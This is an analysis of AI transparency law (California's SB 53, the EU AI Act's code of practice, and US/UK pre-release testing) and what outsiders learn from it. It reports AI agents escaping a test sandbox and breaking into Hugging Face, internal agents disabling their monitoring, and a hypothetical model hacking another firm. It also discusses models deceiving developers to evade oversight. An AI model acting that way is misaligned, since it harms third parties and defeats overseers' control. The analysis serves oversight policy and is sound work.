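The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses third parties to assess risks, secures unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer could apparently comply by describing a weak approach, but it would then be legally required to follow it, unlike with a voluntary framework. When a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version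 and its reasons for the change.

A smaller frontier developer has to include very little in its transparency report: its website, contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards already contain much more, so the duty probably adds little to what readers learn from those two companies, though neither can now stop publishing. It could add more at a company like xAI, which scored zero on risks in the transparency index.

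None of the duties covers safety training methods or algorithms, though a developer may choose to mention them when explaining how it reduces a catastrophic risk. A separate California law, described in the Legislature's summary of SB 53, requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians. It applies to systems released since 2022 and took effect at the same time as SB 53. Companies disclosed least about training data in the transparency index, but the index came out before either law was in force.

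Incident reports depend on a narrow definition. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

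Only the last of these can happen without anyone coming to harm.

### One model from internal use to an incident

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model called Heron, and its engineers begin using it to write code on 1 February. The public can read the company's framework, which explains how the company decides whether to use a model extensively in its own work. The company doesn't have to mention Heron in the framework or otherwise announce that it exists.

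The state may learn about Heron first. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from using Heron internally and reports every three months, the Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary by about the beginning of May. If the company reports every six months instead, and that schedule counts as reasonable, the office might not hear about Heron until August. The office can show the summary only to staff with a specific need to know. Outside researchers can't get it through a public records request because the Legislature exempted these summaries from California's Public Records Act.

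In May the company gives a testing firm access to Heron. This doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, because the main purpose is evaluation, so the company still doesn't have to publish anything. On 1 July it starts selling access to Heron and publishes its transparency report. The public now learns what the company concluded about catastrophic risk, five months after the engineers did. A researcher who works on biological weapons or loss of control can compare the report with the framework and ask whether the company did what it promised. But she has no right to the test questions, the raw results or the model's internals, and the company doesn't have to include in the report when staff began using Heron. If the company had kept Heron for its own use, it would never have had to publish a transparency report.

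On 1 September, Heron breaks into another firm's servers while doing a task for the company's engineers, and copies customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $20 million. The company has to report this only if Heron both deceived it to get around its controls or monitoring and, in doing so, showed that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The company makes this judgement first, and privately. If it decides that it doesn't have to report the incident, the state may never learn of it, and the public will probably find out only if the victim or the company discloses it.

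If the company decides that the definition applies, it has until 16 September to file a report with the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. If it believed people were in immediate danger, it would also have 24 hours to warn an authority that could act. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public can't request it. The researcher might see some trace of it in January or later, in the annual report that the office has to send to the Legislature and the governor, which contains only anonymised and combined information about incidents. If there were few incidents that year, she might guess one of them was Heron's, but she couldn't use the report to study what went wrong.

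The deadline also runs from the day the company discovers the incident. SB 53 does not define "discover", according to Mondaq's legal guide *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore report an incident long after it happens without missing the deadline.

### What a developer may withhold, and what it may not say

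SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed material for five years. This partly solves the problem that readers of a system card can't tell what is missing, because they should at least learn that something was removed. But the rule doesn't help when a developer never wrote the passage in the first place, and a developer that reports only a brief summary may have nothing to redact.

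SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden statement or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million have duties but don't face this penalty. For those that do, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a company that broke the law many times could owe more.

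### The first year

California was slow to set up its official reporting system. In February 2026, according to Mondaq, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released it and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now describes a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but doesn't give a count of what the office has received. The office must report annually on incidents, and the attorney general on reports from employees, but only from 1 January 2027. There is so far no public evidence of how many incidents developers have reported, whether they have all sent their internal-use summaries, or whether anyone in the state government has acted on one.

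There is also little evidence about whether SB 53 made companies publish more. Nobody seems to have compared their documents from before and after January 2026 against the law's requirements. The Astra card and Anthropic's cards are detailed, but both companies published detailed cards in 2025 too. Some frameworks may even have become weaker. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it requires companies to disclose and explain material changes, so outsiders can at least find out that a promise has changed.

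An alleged breach came within six weeks. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, although the model had reached the high-risk threshold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI cited the model's safety report, under which the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy.

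Both sides of this dispute could argue from published documents, and SB 53 had turned a question about a company's promise into one about whether it had broken the law. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous rule, and it published its explanation alongside the disputed model. If companies can decide what their frameworks mean in this way, the duty to comply with them is weak. The strength of that duty largely depends on whether such an explanation counts as a material change, which would need a published justification. The change to Anthropic's threshold for biological and chemical weapons raises the same difficulty. There is no public sign that the attorney general ruled or acted on the Midas Project's claim.

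The public first learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

This reading is too narrow. A model's deception of its developer can be reportable even when nobody is harmed, and the law excludes only deception during tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack. The models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service, moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that exploiting a flaw isn't deception, or that the episode didn't show a materially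 greater risk of catastrophe. KQED may therefore be right that OpenAI had no duty to report, but the text of the law doesn't settle the question. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Whether it filed a report under SB 53 is not public.

In August, OpenAI asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but monitoring helps outsiders only if the developer must report what it finds, and the quoted proposal doesn't mention reporting. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and cited an expert who thought stricter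 rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. OpenAI could want both better safety and a competitive advantage, and the proposal's merits don't depend on which motive is stronger.

### What the lawsuit against OpenAI revealed

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more times than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found on their own.

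The number is striking evidence of an information gap, but it is an allegation in a lawsuit and is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. Eighty brief departures from instructions inside a test environment would be less alarming than a handful of real break-ins. Bonta's office doesn't seem to have the details either. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, but that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, so the full scope of the problem was unknown. OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In a statement to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and said it would continue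 to share information with the attorney general.

As far as the press accounts show, the state got the figure of 80 from this investigation, not from incident reports under SB 53. The public learned it from the lawsuit, four months after the attack. Other states also had to ask, with a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

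Bonta sued OpenAI for public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, and no press account mentions a claim under SB 53. The older laws may have offered stronger remedies. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky, which could cost it far more than $1 million. There is no public record of California collecting a penalty under SB 53, or of a court interpreting it.

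The complaint also mentions an incident that might fit SB 53's definition better than the Hugging Face attack does. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests wouldn't apply, and OpenAI would have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The public has OpenAI's disclosure but can't find out whether the company also reported the incident to the state.

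### Does a penalty for false statements make the disclosures trustworthy?

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and gives it no more than a 2 ("partial") on any of them. Transparency gets a 2 because developers have to disclose a lot but nobody has to check that readers understand it. Accountability gets a 1 ("vague"), mainly because the law requires no independent audit. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", while good governance needs demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

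Some of the ratings cover matters other than disclosure, such as whether a developer must be able to shut a model down, so they don't measure how much outsiders learn. SB 53 gets a zero for data stewardship because it has no provisions on where training data comes from, although a separate California law on documenting training data partly covers this.

The safety framework is fairly described as "disclosure of intentions", but large developers must disclose more than that. At release, a large developer has to summarise the results of its risk assessments as well as its plans for doing them. It also has to comply with its framework, and it can be sued if it lies about the results or its compliance. Before 2026, a company that feared being caught in a false statement could say nothing. Now a large developer has to address these subjects and must not make materially false statements about them,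 and the two duties are more useful together than either would be alone.

The penalty gives companies a reason to be honest, but it does less than an audit would because an honest company can still be wrong. OpenAI would still have said nothing false if it had published only the results of its own hacking test of Astra and left out UK AISI's less flattering ones.

Someone also has to discover that a statement is false, and outsiders usually can't because the evidence is inside the company. The attorney general can demand documents, but his office first needs a reason to look, and the OpenAI case suggests that getting answers may be slow even then. Staff could report false statements to him, and SB 53 protects some of those who do. A company might also write vaguely, because vague statements are hard to prove false.

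A report can also mislead readers without violating the ban on misleading statements, which mainly covers statements about catastrophic risk. METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration of the company's research, but agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

So the penalty gives readers more reason to believe a specific, checkable claim in a transparency report, such as that an outside evaluator tested the model. It does much less to support a broad judgement that risk is low. To check that judgement, a researcher still needs the evidence behind it or an assessment by someone who has seen it.

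### Audit laws in Illinois and California, and New York's RAISE Act

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, left audits out of SB 53. In February 2026 he said audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Legislators in two states took up audit requirements sooner.

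Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest of the state laws, requiring annual independent audits from 2028. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. An auditor could compare what a developer says with what it does, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to do. How much anyone else learns will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and how much of their findings is published. A researcher who read only that a company had complied with its framework would know that someone had checked, but might find nothing to use in her own work.

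Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Despite the headline, the provisions that CBS News describes don't require frontier developers to undergo an audit. If the laws contain no such requirement, the registry will help outsiders judge whether to trust an auditor, but they will learn nothing new about a developer that doesn't hire one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that another law signed that month, SB 1119, does require independent child safety audits of companies that operate companion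 chatbots.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 more closely, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its effects are not yet known. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. It also said that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and publish annual reports. The shorter deadline mainly helps the state. Outside researchers would gain more from the annual reports, if these describe individual companies or incidents in more detail than California's anonymised ones.

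The legislators behind these laws don't think the laws are sufficient. KTVU reports that on 4 September, Wiener joined Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Daniel Didech, who wrote SB 315, in asking the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with verification by independent third parties. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could currently act.

### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

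Federal officials have apparently not overridden state AI laws as of early December 2026, though they have tried several approaches. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state regulation of AI and move towards a single national policy. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it doesn't repeal them. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office, describes other attempts. Congress struck down one proposed ban on state AI regulation, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, and the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state laws.

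The federal government has so far not replaced these state laws with an equivalent disclosure law. NPR notes that the agreement the White House organised with the major AI companies is nonbinding. Newsom was still calling for national regulation when he signed the audit bills in September.

Federal law could still reduce what California learns, even without a direct challenge to SB 53. The act doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. That rule doesn't have to require any report to California. If the office accepted such a rule, developers could report incidents only to the federal government, and California would have less to put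 in its annual report, which is the only view of those incident reports the public is promised.

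## What must developers reveal under the EU's AI Act and its code of practice?

The EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to inform a regulator, the AI Office, whereas California's SB 53 mainly requires them to publish documents. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can obtain much more information from developers than California's emergency office can, but it must keep most of it confidential.

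Articles 53 and 55 of the Act matter most here. Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document each model for the AI Office and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four: evaluating the models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

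The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Systemic risk is also broader than SB 53's catastrophic risk, because it includes large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### How the code relates to the law

The Act gives little detail on how a company should carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

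Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, and *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that they must satisfy the AI Office that their own measures meet those duties. A company that follows the code can still be fined, but the AI Office will take its adherence into account when setting the amount.

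The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made the same promises as OpenAI about risk assessment and incident reports, but must find another way to show that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI must still document its models, but outsiders can't look up in the code what it has agreed to document.

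### The four documents

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Complete when the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office, if it asks; businesses that build on the model get the parts meant for them | Nothing, though the code encourages publication |
| Safety framework | Final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days | A summary, under a condition |
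| Model Report | When the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | The AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary, under the same condition |
| Serious incident report | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing |

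The Model Documentation Form covers much of what the Astra system card left out. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's headings, which include the model's architecture and size, how the developer trained it and why it made those choices, where the data came from, and how much energy and computing power it used. But the AI Office has to request the form. Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, says the Office must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. The Office may therefore have no form for a model it has had no reason to ask about.

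Businesses that build on a model can also ask for further information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. This doesn't help an academic who only wants to study the model.

The safety framework resembles the ones OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's chapter on safety and security, contains two additions that would interest an outside researcher. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, and justify the estimate. It must also check at least once a year whether it has kept to its framework, and record any breaches and the reasons for them. Such a record might have helped settle the dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. However, the code requires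 the developer to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates. The Office would apparently have to ask for the yearly check.

### What goes into a Model Report

The Model Report is the most informative of the four, and it touches on all five classes of information that insiders have. On capabilities, the developer must provide every evaluation result relevant to systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more samples. They let the office see what the model actually did, whereas readers of a system card can see this only in examples the company picked.

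The developer must also attach any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. So a signatory can't simply leave out an unflattering test, as a developer can under SB 53.

On safety training, the report must describe all the safeguards and their limitations. The code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to spot. The developer need only give a "high-level" account of how it trained the model, so the account might be no more useful for repeating the training than the three paragraphs in the Astra card.

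In the report, the developer should also tell the AI Office about any new algorithm or scaling law that changes the risks, and say whether the model's chain of thought has become harder to read. The report must also cover how the developer decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

Each developer of a model of this kind must tell the AI Office how it has used the model internally so far, including to build and oversee other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, with what help from AI, and how its more advanced models may differ from the current ones.

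Developers must disclose all this only when they put a model on the market, so a model they keep for internal use doesn't trigger a report. After that, they must update the report if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

### Incident reports

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so poor monitoring can delay these reports too.

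Suppose that Heron, the invented model that broke into another firm's servers on 1 September, was also on sale in the EU. Under the code, its developer would have to report a serious cyberattack like this one even without the deception that California's law makes a condition for reporting. If the developer learned of the attack on the day it happened, its first report would be due by 6 September. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report would explain the root cause, including the prompts and outputs that led to the attack and the safeguards that failed.

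A safety researcher would learn a lot from such a report, but the code doesn't require the developer or the AI Office to publish any of it. Latham & Watkins note that the code also doesn't settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which leaves developers some leeway.

### When does the public get a summary?

Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The safety chapter includes no test for necessity and names no one to judge it, so the developer initially decides. A developer could argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, while someone who thinks outside scrutiny catches mistakes could argue that it nearly always is. The code slightly supports the second view, since its terms are meant to be interpreted in light of the aim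 of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could also press a company that published nothing.

Even when a summary is necessary, the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but only at a high level, and the code sets no deadline for publishing it. A detailed system card would probably meet these requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic might therefore comply by publishing only what they already do, and a reader wouldn't know which parts of a card the EU required.

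SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with every new frontier model, with no such condition. The EU's rule therefore probably adds little to what the public sees from the largest American companies. It could matter more for a developer whose models fall between the two laws' computing thresholds.

The Act requires developers to publish one document, a summary of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had given only sketchy information for it, or none. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders, although safety researchers could use it too.

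### Independent evaluators and the exemptions

Before a model with systemic risk goes on the market, signatories must test it themselves and have qualified independent evaluators test it too. They must give the evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also provide enough computing power and time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. "Adequate" is still vague, and researchers have proposed levels of access to define it more precisely.

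A developer can skip the outside tests in two cases. One is when it has looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then justify this in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. How easily a company can use this exemption depends on how many organisations count as qualified, and nearly a year after publishing the code, the AI Office was still working out which ones do. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified evaluators should be.

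The other case is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores at most slightly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other reason to think it riskier. A new flagship would usually score too high to qualify. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might well qualify, which seems a sensible way to save evaluators' time.

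The exemption's weak point is that the reference can be any model that was on the market before the code came out, even one nobody assessed under the code, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. As with Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a mistake about the older model would carry over to the newer one. The exemption also removes the duty to publish a summary, so outsiders might never learn that a developer had relied on it.

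After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and its least restricted version, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe under the code. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. This is the code's most direct benefit to outside researchers, because they can choose their own questions and publish the answers. But this access begins only after release, and each developer initially decides how many evaluators are enough.

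### The first use of the Commission's powers

The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and models already on sale on that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and in serious cases restrict a model or take it off the EU market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

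The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August. That is more likely than the 29 August date in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

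According to Euractiv, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but they seem to have been the milder kind. Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv says that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission sends a second request before it can fine the company for not responding.

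In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports, says that the two companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Some reports called this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission could still open investigations.

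According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also told them that the AI Office had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still didn't have an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

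This is discouraging evidence about the reporting system. More than three months after the Hugging Face attack, a regulator entitled to receive prompt reports was asking for a basic count. But it could at least ask, and the public learned from Virkkunen's answer that the companies had reported to Brussels, which is more than it knows about reports to California.

A legal dispute could reduce what the AI Office learns about incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under the code, signatories are supposed to track and report incidents over a model's whole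 lifecycle, which fits the Commission's reading better, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. If the lawyers are right, developers could keep pre-release accidents from the AI Office, and outsiders have few other ways of finding out about them.

### What outside researchers gain from a better-informed regulator

The Act's confidentiality rules bind everyone who receives information under it, so the AI Office can't simply pass on what it learns from a Model Report about, say, character training. But if a report showed that a safeguard was weak, the Office could make the company fix it, and the public would be safer without knowing why. This helps researchers who want someone competent to check on the companies, but it doesn't help them choose research projects, because they can't read the reports themselves.

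The AI Office could also make public documents more trustworthy by comparing a company's system card with the unredacted report and asking about any differences, much as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Companies that know the office can do this may write more carefully. METR published what it found, but the code doesn't require the AI Office to do so.

A researcher who wants insider knowledge could also go to work for the AI Office. She would see reports from several developers, while an employee of one company sees mainly that company's information, and she wouldn't be helping to build the models. Like an employee, she would have to keep what she learned secret. She would learn less about any one company than its employees do, because she would be reading its account of its training and couldn't run experiments there or talk to the people who did the work.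 The job might still be a good substitute for working at a developer if she is interested in capabilities, incidents and company decisions, but probably not if she wants to know in detail how the training works.

The AI Office needs enough staff to make use of what it receives. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 people there worked on AI safety shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit. They assumed the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would give each company about three to eight of those 40 people. That might be enough to read the reports closely, but the same people may also have to follow up on incidents, run their own tests and deal with companies that haven't signed the code. The drafters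 also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

The AI Office has begun to build its technical capacity. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also asked for. The Commission is preparing secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, the Commission relies largely on what the companies and their evaluators tell it. The drafters complained in 2025 that the staff, though excellent, were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow frontier developments. The AI Office has since taken on enforcement as well.

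## What do government testers learn before a model's release, and how much do they pass on?

The AI Office mostly reads what developers tell it about their models. In the United States and Britain, government scientists test the models themselves, often before the public can use them, so they can discover things the developer didn't know or left out of its documents. But developers take part voluntarily, and the two governments differ a lot in how much they tell everyone else.

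### How the agreements grew

UK AISI started first. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, according to its blog. Two months later it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research findings and access to models.

The American institute got its own access in August 2024, when it signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would let the institute use major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda weren't legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). The two governments then jointly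 tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their results in November and December 2024.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, re-established the American institute as CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and international competition. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement doesn't state how early a company must hand over a model, or whether the company can stop CAISI from publishing the results. By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work still carries the name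 CAISI.

UK AISI's arrangements have grown similarly. In September 2025 it described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, and that December it signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. On the day of CAISI's announcement, it also announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate dangerous capabilities and test safeguards. UK AISI's blog lists no such partnership with xAI.

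### What the testers receive and look for

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave each institute two versions of the model, one close to the version it planned to launch and one that refused fewer requests about hacking. Testers need the second kind because if a model refuses to attack a simulated network, they don't learn how much it could help someone who got past the refusal or stole the weights. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, which ordinary users of closed models can't get.

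CAISI concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives as examples of "demonstrable" risks. Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part in its evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers might, for example, compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons. Officials could then know something about the model that most of its developers don't, and outsiders probably wouldn't see the result.

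UK AISI tests for more kinds of problems. In November 2025 it published misalignment tests of three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released, and in April 2026 it reported on whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. UK AISI's researchers have also tested how well the monitors that frontier companies use internally withstand attacks. So the British testers sometimes see part of the systems around a model as well as the model itself.

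### More than 40 evaluations, but few reports

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies still hadn't released. By early June it had published at least five reports, covering the two joint tests from 2024, several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. One report can cover several evaluations, but most of the evaluations clearly remain private.

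Of the five reports CAISI has published, only the two from 2024 cover American models before their release. The other three cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders need those reports less, because a well-equipped university group could have run similar tests itself.

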